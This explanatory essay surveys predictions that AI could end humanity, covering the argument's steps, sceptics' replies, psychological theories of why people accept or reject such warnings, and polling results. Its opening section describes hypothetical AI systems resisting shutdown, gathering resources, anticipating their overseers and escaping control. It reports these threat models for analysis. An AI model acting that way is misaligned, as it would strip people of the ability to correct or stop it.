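# Why People Accept or Reject Predictions That AI Will End Humanity

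## What the predictions claim and what accepting them means

Some AI researchers, company executives and writers predict that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being. The neutral term for such a claim is "extinction prediction". Critics prefer "doom narrative", and call people who think the outcome likely "doomers". The predictions concern systems that nobody has built yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, wrote in September 2026 that AI had a better than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low", GDN Online reported.

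The claim that AI could end humanity took about twelve years to spread from academic philosophy to a mass audience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through scenarios in which AI threatens human existence in *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes as influential. In May 2023 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and many others signed a one-sentence statement, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In September 2025 Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller whose title states its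 thesis. Their institute has studied the danger for two decades. A year later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", which drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

### The argument in outline

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for extinction to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The four-line version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* puts more weight on goals that clash with human welfare. A newcomer needs slightly more than either:

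1. Companies will build AI systems far more capable than people, and these systems will pursue goals on their own.
2. Their goals will differ from ours, because nobody knows how to specify or instil exactly what people want.
3. Whatever its goals, such a system will have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal.
4. People will fail to control it, because it will plan better than they do.
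5. There will be no second chance. People who have lost control to a more capable system cannot win it back, and they die in the conflict or as a side effect of what the system is doing.

The claim about goals starts from how developers make these systems. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that developers grow AI more than they engineer it. They begin with billions of random numbers, nudge each one according to whether it made the right output more or less likely, and repeat the process billions of times. The result works, but nobody designed the mechanism inside it. Training also acts directly on behaviour and only indirectly on the goals the system ends up with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured humans who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy. Once humans controlled their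 surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win human approval might, with enough power, find that drugging people gets it the most approval.

The third step is called instrumental convergence. A system that no longer exists cannot achieve anything, so self-preservation serves nearly every goal, even one that looks harmless. Swoboda and colleagues add an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965, that an AI able to improve its own intelligence could do so faster and faster. Good called this an intelligence explosion. It would leave people little time to notice a mistake and correct it.

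Other predictions involve people misusing AI. A small group could use it to design and release a lethal pathogen, in which case the AI's own goals would hardly matter. Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse as a separate pathway, though loss of control is the more prominent worry in the literature.

### Where sceptics break the chain

Cappelen and colleagues describe four layers of safety: scientific barriers, a worldwide ban, AI systems whose goals give them no reason to destroy us, and reliable ways to detect and disable systems that do have a reason. Humanity survives if any one layer holds, so a sceptic needs to defend only one, and the chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. Differences in confidence compound. Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed arrives at about a 6% chance of destruction, while someone who says 80% arrives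 at about 41%.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of today's language models, doubts that current methods will lead to such capable systems, because he thinks making the models larger will not teach them to plan. Other sceptics question whether intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising. Cappelen and colleagues reply that millions of merely human-level systems, in charge of much of the economy and its weapons, could be dangerous enough. They add that a shortage of ideas or data might hold AI back for decades, but hardly for the thousands of years they are considering. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods could produce AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. That result is now dated, as by September 2026 Axios was reporting "breathtaking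 leaps" in AI's autonomy, its cyber capability and its ability to speed up AI research itself.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the point about goals. In a 2024 interview with *El País* that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Others expect such systems to have no goals of their own, and 37% of Field's respondents agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals. Cappelen and colleagues concede that humanity could survive an AI that was merely indifferent to people. But they think indifference is unstable, because an indifferent system would still compete with people for resources, and if it went off on its own, the companies would start work on another they could exploit.

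More practical sceptics expect people to keep control of AI. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a five-point scale of agreement, academics averaged 2.93 and AI safety researchers 1.29, though only about ten safety researchers took part. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related position, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which holds that people will get many opportunities to step in before disaster. Believers answer that a system able to out-plan its overseers would anticipate attempts to turn it off. Small risks also add up over time. A safeguard with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years.

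People also doubt the last step. Some expect smaller accidents first, bad enough to frighten governments into a ban. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the historical evidence for this is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended airship travel, but car crashes kill over a million people a year and cars keep getting bigger. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop development, and their title begins with "if", so a reader who is confident of a ban can accept their thesis and still expect humanity to survive. Others doubt that losing control means dying. They think AI systems might take over world government and otherwise leave humans to flourish, or confine them to something like a wildlife refuge.

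### Extinction, existential risk and p(doom)

Whether life in such a refuge counts as the predicted catastrophe depends on the word a speaker uses. "Extinction" is the strict term, meaning that no humans remain. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) write in *Extinction of the human species* that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. It would also have to unfold faster than we could learn about the threat and respond.

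Existential risk is broader than extinction. Bostrom's definition, in *Existential Risks* (2002), covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An irrecoverable collapse or a permanent tyranny could qualify even if billions of people survived. Swoboda and colleagues propose using the term mainly for extinction, since that is what most people in the AI debate are discussing. Cappelen and colleagues include near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices, but exclude a world in which AI merely holds political power.

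P(doom) is a person's own probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective estimate with no standard method of calculation, and says that people use it to refer to different outcomes. Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

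Two people can both say "10%" and mean different outcomes over different periods. In Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), also put the danger from AI at about one in ten, but his estimate was for existential catastrophe, which some people could survive, over a hundred years. Spread evenly across the century, Ord's 10% comes to about 1% a decade, so on timing alone Hubinger's figure is about ten times as high.

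Two predictions can give the same number but imply different levels of risk if only one is conditional. Ord's 10% estimate assumes a roughly even chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task will arrive this century. If nearly all the danger depends on its arrival, the estimate implies a risk of about 20% in the case where it does arrive. Someone who says "10%, if we build superintelligence" is then only half as pessimistic as Ord.

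### Assent, concern and priority

The word "accept" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean assent, which is agreeing that the outcome is likely or at least possible. It can mean concern, which is worrying about the outcome, whatever probability one gives it. It can also mean priority, which is ranking prevention above other public issues or acting on it. For example, a nurse might tell a pollster that AI could quite possibly end humanity, and that she worries about it a little when it comes up on the news. When the pollster reads out a list of public problems, she picks hospital staffing, rents and crime. She has never given money, written to a politician or changed her vote because of AI, and does not expect to. She assents and is a little concerned, but she does not treat the issue as a priority. A newspaper could truthfully report that she believes AI may end humanity, but campaigners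 could not count on her support.

People can also want the risk of extinction from AI to be a priority without thinking extinction is likely. The signatories of the 2023 statement asked for the risk to be made a global priority but gave no probability, so someone who put extinction at 1% could sincerely sign it. Ord argued that a one-in-a-hundred risk would still deserve that priority. Even among people who know the technology, the two attitudes are only loosely related. In Field's survey of experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both.

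Much public criticism of extinction predictions is about which harms should take priority. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and others argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. They find no evidence for critics' claim that extinction talk caused the surge of investment, and suggest that ChatGPT led to both the investment and the fear. Even if the critics are right about the distraction, each of the five steps could still be true.

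### Why people believe it and whether it is true

Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. If the post was marketing, that would explain why it appeared, and perhaps why so many people came to believe it. It would not show that the argument is wrong, because whether a future system resists shutdown does not depend on Anthropic's share price. Coxon, a researcher who gave up a job to issue a warning, is probably sincere, but sincere people are often mistaken.

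Disbelief has causes too, and one may be unfamiliarity with the arguments. Field found that the experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned, and that 63% of the whole sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concludes that warnings should begin by teaching the concepts. But people who already think the danger absurd have little reason to read about it, so the lack of concern may have come first. Neither explanation shows whether an advanced AI would try to preserve itself.

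Motive does matter to a reader who cannot follow the technical argument and believes it because Hubinger does. That reader has good reason to ask what Hubinger stands to gain. If he stands to gain a great deal, his testimony is weaker evidence, and the reader is back to not knowing whether the argument is right.

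## Psychological theories of how people respond to extinction warnings

Few people who hear an extinction prediction can check the technical argument themselves, so their reaction must depend partly on something else. Psychologists have identified many possible influences, mostly through research on other subjects, such as nuclear power, compound interest and patriotism, and people who write about AI apply them by analogy. Many of those writers are campaigners who want to know why their warnings fail, so they write more about disbelief than about belief.

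### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands how risky they thought thirty activities and technologies were, from swimming to nuclear power. They also scored each hazard on nine qualities, including how new it was, how voluntary the risk was, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of these scores were correlated and could be reduced to two underlying factors. "Dread risk" covers hazards that people expect to be catastrophic and fatal, and that frighten them at a gut level. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Researchers call this way of studying fear the psychometric paradigm.

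The finding has held up well. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, asked Americans the same questions online in 2013 and got almost the same ranking of risks. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion. Nuclear power averaged 64, second only to handguns, while motor vehicles averaged 50, although cars kill and injure far more people. Dread also mattered more than it had in 1978. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, found the same two factors with 382 people and a list that included newer worries such as global warming and fake news. But the pattern was clear only in the averages, and individual ratings supported it only modestly. The theory therefore explains why the public fears some hazards more than others better than it explains why some people are more afraid than others.

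Extinction by AI would score near the top on most of the nine qualities. It would be new, it would kill everyone at once, and nobody could escape it by being careful. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI in general as high in novelty and low in perceived control. The theory therefore suggests that people will accept predictions of extinction. But participants rated how risky a technology seemed and did not estimate the probability of a particular event, so the theory is a better guide to how concerned people are than to whether they believe the prediction.

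Fear of AI may also fade as people use it. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found that the more benefit people saw in a technology, the less risk they saw in it. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work sees its benefits every day and gradually gets used to AI.

### Films, memories and science fiction

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. In a 1973 paper, they asked people whether the letter K is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. Most chose the first because words that start with K are easier to think of, but K is more common in third place. The shortcut usually works because common things are easy to recall, but it misleads people when something is memorable for another reason, such as heavy news coverage.

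*The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have given millions of people an easily recalled picture of machines turning on humans, so the availability heuristic could make people more likely to accept predictions that AI will end humanity. But nobody can recall a real case, which could have the opposite effect. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, observes in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people have heard many predictions of the end of the world and that all of them have been wrong so far. Memory is a poor guide to the danger, because people would remember no extinctions whether it was large or small.

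Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, expect real events to move people more than fiction does. They work for the Seismic Foundation and other organisations, and they want the public to demand AI regulation. They report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample because it shifted opinion about a catastrophe that had not happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that millions remembered bombed cities. That may be right, but they devised this explanation to fit a case that seemed to contradict their view.

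Films can also make a warning easier to dismiss. If a listener's only picture of AI takeover is a killer robot, the prediction sounds like a film plot, and Trippenbach and colleagues think audiences group it with superhero villains. PauseAI adds that in films the hero usually wins. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars, who complained that stories of superintelligence and takeover distract the public from what the technology can do now. The interviews recorded the scholars' impressions of the public and did not test how audiences respond. The same film could make one viewer believe the prediction and another laugh at it, and finding out which reaction is more common would require showing people the film and asking them.

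### Trusted sources and elite cues

Most people's political opinions depend heavily on whom they listen to. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, sets out the main theory, in which people accept the messages they notice unless they recognise a conflict with their values. When prominent figures agree, the people who follow the news most closely move furthest towards the shared view. When they split along party lines, attentive people on opposing sides move further apart. People who pay little attention barely move in either case.

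Geoffrey Cohen showed in 2003 that party cues can outweigh a policy's content. He gave students descriptions of a welfare programme, generous in one version and strict in the other, and told them which party supported it. Liberal students backed the strict programme if they thought Democrats did, and conservative students backed the generous one if they thought Republicans did. The students believed that the policy's content had decided their view. John Bullock later found that when people had a fair amount of information about a policy, they responded to that information at least as much as to the party. Cues should therefore matter most on subjects people know little about, such as AI extinction.

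Until political parties take sides, the relevant cues come from scientists and executives. The 2023 statement should raise agreement because its signatories are famous, but people who follow Gary Marcus or Melanie Mitchell have received the opposite cue. The theory predicts that people's opinions will follow the cues they hear, but it doesn't predict whether overall agreement will rise.

News organisations and officials also decide how much people hear about a risk. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause strong public concern. They proposed that the social response to a hazard can magnify or dampen it. Because the framework allows for both, it is useful for describing what happened but hard to prove wrong.

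### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, knowing that they will die makes people anxious, and they control this anxiety by holding on to a culture that gives life some purpose beyond survival. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend their culture more firmly. In a 1994 test, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked some Americans to imagine their own death and others to imagine watching television. Those who had imagined their death then expressed more pro-American views.

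Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message as blunt as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers the same defence, so that most of the public will dismiss it. Extinction should be an especially harsh reminder of death, since it would also destroy the nation or family that people count on to outlast them. But what people defend depends on what they already believe. Someone with faith in technological progress could defend that faith by rejecting the prediction, while someone who thinks big companies are reckless, or whose religion teaches that the world will end, could defend that belief by accepting it.

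The evidence for the theory is also much weaker than its fame suggests. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 1994 study across 21 laboratories with over 2,000 participants. Some laboratories used a procedure that experts in the theory had approved, and the others designed their own. On average, people who had thought about death were more pro-American than the rest by only 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the true difference could easily be zero.

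Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected that the project had departed from its published plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each group at each laboratory. When they dropped the smaller laboratories, the effect appeared. In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then ran the analysis under 45 combinations of rules for whom to include. Most combinations produced evidence against the effect, so the favourable result depends on an unusual choice of rules.

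Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed more than 640 older experiments on terror management theory and found that their statistical tools often gave conflicting results. They concluded that some real effects probably exist, but that most of the studies were too small to detect them reliably and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise future researchers to expect a small correlation of about 0.18. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critical blog post, suggested that the review might be the "nail in the coffin" for the theory.

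A large test supported the part of the theory that says reminders of death bring death to mind. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had over 3,400 people in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain, then complete words such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". People who had written about death produced more death-related words, and the effect was stronger straight away than after a delay. Many of the theory's supporters assume the opposite order, in which people suppress thoughts of death at first and the thoughts return later. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* treats this conflict as a serious problem for them.

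An extinction warning may well make people think about dying, but the evidence that this leads them to reject the warning is poor. Trippenbach and colleagues are too confident when they call the mechanism well established.

### Repeated doubling

If a country has 974 cases of a disease and the number doubles every three days, it will have about a million cases in thirty days, because ten doublings multiply the starting number by 1,024. After fifteen days it will have only about 31,000, and half of the final total arrives in the last three days. Someone who instead added 974 cases every three days would expect fewer than 11,000 by day thirty.

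In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) gave this problem to students at Swiss universities and asked them to answer by intuition. One group was told that cases doubled every three days, and its median guess was 256,000, or about eight doublings. The other group was told that cases grew by 26% a day, which is the same rate, and its median guess was 15,000. That is roughly four doublings, or about one sixty-seventh of the correct answer. In both groups, more than 80% of the students thought that most other participants would guess too low, yet the median guess in each group was itself too low.

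People tend to underestimate exponential growth, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it makes warnings about AI feel unrealistic, because many of these warnings depend on AI systems improving AI at an accelerating rate. A capability that doubled every six months would be 1,024 times as great after five years. Someone who expected steady progress would find an accurate description of the fifth year absurd.

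Teichman and Zamir (2022) describe a 1970s experiment in which Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked participants to extend a series of figures. Ninety percent gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the experiment as flawed research that scientists have cited more and more since the pandemic began. One difficulty is that the researchers marked answers against a curve that never slowed. Real growth often does slow, so a low guess can be sensible. Schonger and Sele avoided this problem by stating the growth rate in the question, and their students still answered far too low.

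The bias is therefore real, but it only partly explains why people reject extinction predictions. People disagree about whether AI progress will keep accelerating, and an expert who expects a shortage of data to slow it down is not making an arithmetic mistake. The bias also affects only judgments about how fast AI will advance, so someone who understands exponential growth could still expect people to keep control of AI.

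Underestimating exponential growth seems easy to correct, unlike most of the other proposed causes of disbelief. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to predict coronavirus cases fifteen days ahead. Participants who worked through the estimate in three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than those who guessed in one go, and they were more willing to support restrictions. In another experiment, conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which the researchers connect with President Trump's remarks about the virus. That would be an example of an elite cue, but the researchers recorded only participants' ideology, not whether they had heard Trump's remarks.

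### Remote from ordinary life

People remember information better when they relate it to themselves. In 1977 Timothy Rogers and colleagues showed people a list of adjectives and asked a question about each. Participants remembered more of the words when asked whether the word described them than when asked about its sound or meaning. Many later experiments have replicated this self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people can't connect extinction to their own experience, as they can the loss of a job or a child's unhappiness. Extinction was the weakest theme in their message test. But Rogers measured memory, and a person can remember a claim without believing it, so the effect is better evidence that people will forget a warning than that they will reject it.

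Psychological distance is a related idea. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope found in 1998 that people describe an activity planned for next year by its purpose, and one planned for tomorrow by its practical steps. They and others extended the idea to events that are far away, unlikely or happening to strangers, which people also tend to think about abstractly. An extinction prediction is usually about the future and always about something unprecedented. This would make people slow to worry about extinction, but they might still agree with the prediction when a pollster asks.

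*Are the robots taking over*, a 2024 paper on perceptions of AI, proposes that attitudes to AI depend partly on how close people are to it. According to a summary by DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with over 10,000 Americans and Britons found that people worried more about immediate harms such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity. Distance could explain this, but a simpler explanation could be that the immediate harms are more certain.

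Other people may find the prediction hard to accept because of what they would have to give up. Leon Festinger argued in 1957 that holding two conflicting beliefs causes discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, and that people change one of the beliefs to relieve it. In the best-known experiment, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the task more highly, apparently because such a small payment did not justify the lie.

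An extinction prediction can cause cognitive dissonance because it conflicts with saving for a pension and expecting one's children to grow old. PauseAI suggests that people resolve the conflict by deciding that the scientists warning them are seeking attention or working for the industry. It also quotes Bengio, who said it is hard to accept that something you have worked on for decades might be very dangerous to humanity. Dissonance can also keep people believing a prediction. Someone who has resigned from a good job to warn the public would find it painful to conclude that there was no danger.

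Dissonance theory has also had trouble with replication. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported an experiment in 39 laboratories with about 4,900 people. Participants who wrote an essay against their own opinion changed their attitudes more than those who wrote a neutral one. But stressing that participants were free to refuse made no difference, although the theory implies that it should.

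### Fitting risks to a group's values

Cultural cognition is the theory that people accept or dismiss a risk according to what it means for their group's values. It grew out of the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that societies choose which dangers to fear. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested a version of it in 2009 with nanotechnology, which few Americans knew much about. People who received no information had similar views of the technology, whatever their values. After reading the same balanced account of its risks and benefits, people who favoured free markets became more confident in it, and those who favoured equality and collective responsibility became more worried.

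As with AI extinction, people formed views about nanotechnology without much direct experience of it. But the theory predicts how a group will respond only when it is clear what the warning stands for. Someone who distrusts corporations might accept the prediction as a criticism of reckless companies, or reject it as billionaires boasting about the power of their products. Someone who dislikes regulation might reject the prediction because the usual remedy is government control, even if they also distrust those companies.

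*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* draws on cultural theory and the psychometric paradigm, and reports that earlier research found that people who see one technological hazard as threatening tend to see others the same way. People's general outlook on technology might therefore affect how they respond to extinction warnings more than anything in the argument about AI does. Evidence for the stronger claims about cultural cognition is mixed. Kahan reported that people who are good with numbers are the most likely to misread data that conflict with their politics, but attempts to replicate this result have had varying success.

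### Telling the theories apart

A commentator can attribute a rise in agreement after a prominent warning to dread or trust in scientists, and a fall to terror management or cognitive dissonance. Because these theories together can fit any result, they explain neither outcome until someone shows which mechanism was operating. Until then, either side can pick a theory that makes its opponents look irrational.

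The theories do disagree about particular cases, such as a warning that mentions the reader's own children. Trippenbach and colleagues cite both terror management and the self-reference effect to explain why extinction messages fail, but the two theories make opposing predictions here. If the messages fail because they lack personal relevance, mentioning the children should hold the reader's attention. It should instead make the reader more defensive if the problem is fear of death. To test this, an experimenter could give half the readers the personal version and also measure death-related thoughts, using the incomplete words from the study by Rife and colleagues.

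Researchers could separate the effect of distance in time from that of dread by changing the date in a warning. Extinction in 2030 would be no more fatal or catastrophic than extinction in 2100, so a large difference in worry would suggest that distance was the cause. Researchers could also measure the effect of elite cues by attributing the same warning to different speakers, and test cultural cognition by attaching different remedies to it.

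*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk about existential risk from AI. The median estimate of the risk, if people develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it, and people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. This counts against the idea that such a warning automatically provokes denial. But the audience chose to attend and was already very worried, so the survey cannot show how the warning would affect people who would never have gone. It also had no comparison group that heard a different talk.

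The tests below would be more informative. In each, researchers would randomly assign participants where possible and ask separately how likely they think extinction is and how much they worry about it, because several of the theories concern only one of the two.

| Theory | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dread and unfamiliarity | Acceptance, fading with use | Follow the same people as they begin using AI daily |
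| Availability heuristic | Acceptance if films supply the example, rejection if people look for a real one | Show a takeover film or a report of a real AI accident |
| Elite cues | Depends on the speaker | Keep the text and change who says it |
| Terror management | Mostly rejection | Compare warnings with and without explicit mention of the reader's death |
| Exponential growth bias | Rejection of fast timelines | Teach doubling first, then give the warning |
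| Self-reference effect | Little interest or recall | Add the reader's job or family to the warning |
| Psychological distance | Little worry, whatever the assent | Change only the date |
| Cognitive dissonance | Rejection among people with most to give up | Compare AI employees with similar engineers in other fields |
| Science-fiction association | Rejection | Describe the same scenario with and without robots |
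| Cultural cognition | Depends on the group's values | Attach a regulatory or a free-market remedy |

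## What opinion polls find and how far wording decides it

Published figures for how many Americans accept the extinction prediction run from 4% to 53%, mostly because polls ask different questions. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The same month, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone can think that AI may well kill everybody and still think that nuclear war is more likely to.

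The 53% comes from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), which asked people to rate several predictions about AI. Two months earlier, YouGov (2025) let Americans choose up to three causes of extinction from a list. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name three causes without a list.

| Poll | Question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025, 1,770 US adults | Will AI destroy humanity at some point? | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
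| YouGov, April 2023, 1,000 US citizens | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| YouGov, same poll | How likely is AI to end the human race? (no date) | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023, 2,444 US adults | How likely is extinction by AI within 50 years? | Moderately likely or more | 22% |
| YouGov, August 2025, 1,128 US citizens | Which of these are likeliest to cause extinction? (up to three) | Chose "robots / artificial intelligence" | 16% |
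| Rethink Priorities, April 2023, as above | How likely is extinction by AI within 10 years? | Moderately likely or more | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, July–August 2024, 1,452 British adults | What three things are likeliest to cause extinction within 100 years? (no list) | Wrote AI or robots | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023, as above | Which one of these is the likeliest cause of extinction? | Chose AI | 4% |

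### What people mean by "likely"

Yahoo/YouGov asked how likely it was that each of five predictions would "come true at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered very likely, 34% somewhat likely, 32% not very likely and 14% not likely at all. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) summarized this in its headline as "most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day", though only the 20% who answered very likely came close to saying that.

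Many respondents seem to have been too ready to answer "likely". Majorities rated all five predictions likely, including that AI will never surpass human intelligence (61%) and that it will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it (63%). Those shares total 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have rated both likely, although the two predictions are hard to reconcile. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content acquiescence, and people with no settled opinion are especially prone to it.

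People may read "somewhat likely" as "it could happen", so they could sensibly give that answer to two conflicting predictions. Pollsters could check for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a poll states, by giving half the sample the opposite prediction, that humanity will survive AI. If people are answering consistently, the shares calling each prediction likely should add up to about 100%.

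In the same Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. At least 6% of respondents therefore thought AI was likely to destroy humanity without expecting its overall effect to be mostly negative. Some of them may have been thinking of a remote possibility, and others were probably clicking through a long questionnaire without much thought.

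Yahoo/YouGov offered a "not sure" answer when it asked about the general effect of AI, and 13% chose it, but the five predictions had no such option. Without it, people who have never thought about extinction have to pick a side. YouGov (2026) included the option in spring 2026 when it asked 1,099 US citizens how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Eighteen percent were very concerned, 27% somewhat, 22% not very and 16% not at all, while 18% were not sure. Those very or somewhat concerned made up 45% of the sample, but 54% of those who gave an opinion. If the unsure divided like everyone else, removing "not sure" could therefore produce a majority.

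Yahoo/YouGov's figure is also high compared with other recent results. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters called extinction by AI likely. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", and some people may take it to include the ruin of society.

### Concern and the scale that measures it

Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who say they are "concerned" about extinction could be reporting how probable they think it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. A parent who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly tick "very concerned" because her children would die if it happened. In its own 2023 poll, the organization asked instead how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and 72% said only a little or not at all.

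Naming a cause also makes people more likely to say they are concerned. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also worry about it ending. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it.

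The number of "concerned" answers offered also matters. For *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), the survey company Verasight asked 1,509 US adults how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans". They could answer "extremely", "very", "somewhat" or "not at all" concerned, or say they were unfamiliar with the topic. The share who were concerned is 69% if "somewhat" is included and 41% if it isn't. The question was also about domination, which is a milder outcome than extinction.

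In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. This does not fit the idea that fear of AI fades as people use it, though age may explain part of the difference. Sixty percent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over, and younger people were probably using the tools more.

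The pattern persisted as AI became more common. In a late 2024 YouGov poll reported by MarketingProfs, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. But in YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27% expected it to be bad. Regular users may take both the benefits and the risks of AI more seriously. None of these polls followed the same people as they started using AI, so fear could still fade with use.

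### Choosing a cause from a list, or from memory

Asking people for the most likely cause of extinction reveals very little about how probable they think extinction is. Someone who believes humanity will almost certainly survive can still pick nuclear war, and so can someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 30% and by nuclear war at 40%. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, the lowest share for any specific threat on the list. AI's share would probably have been higher if people had been able to choose more than one threat, as YouGov's respondents could.

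Poll respondents can rate every threat as likely, but they have to compare threats when they can choose only a few. In 2023 a quarter of Americans told YouGov that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In 2025, when respondents could choose only three causes, 2% picked it. The figure for AI fell proportionally much less, from 44% to 16%, so belief in the danger from AI is evidently firmer than belief in an alien threat.

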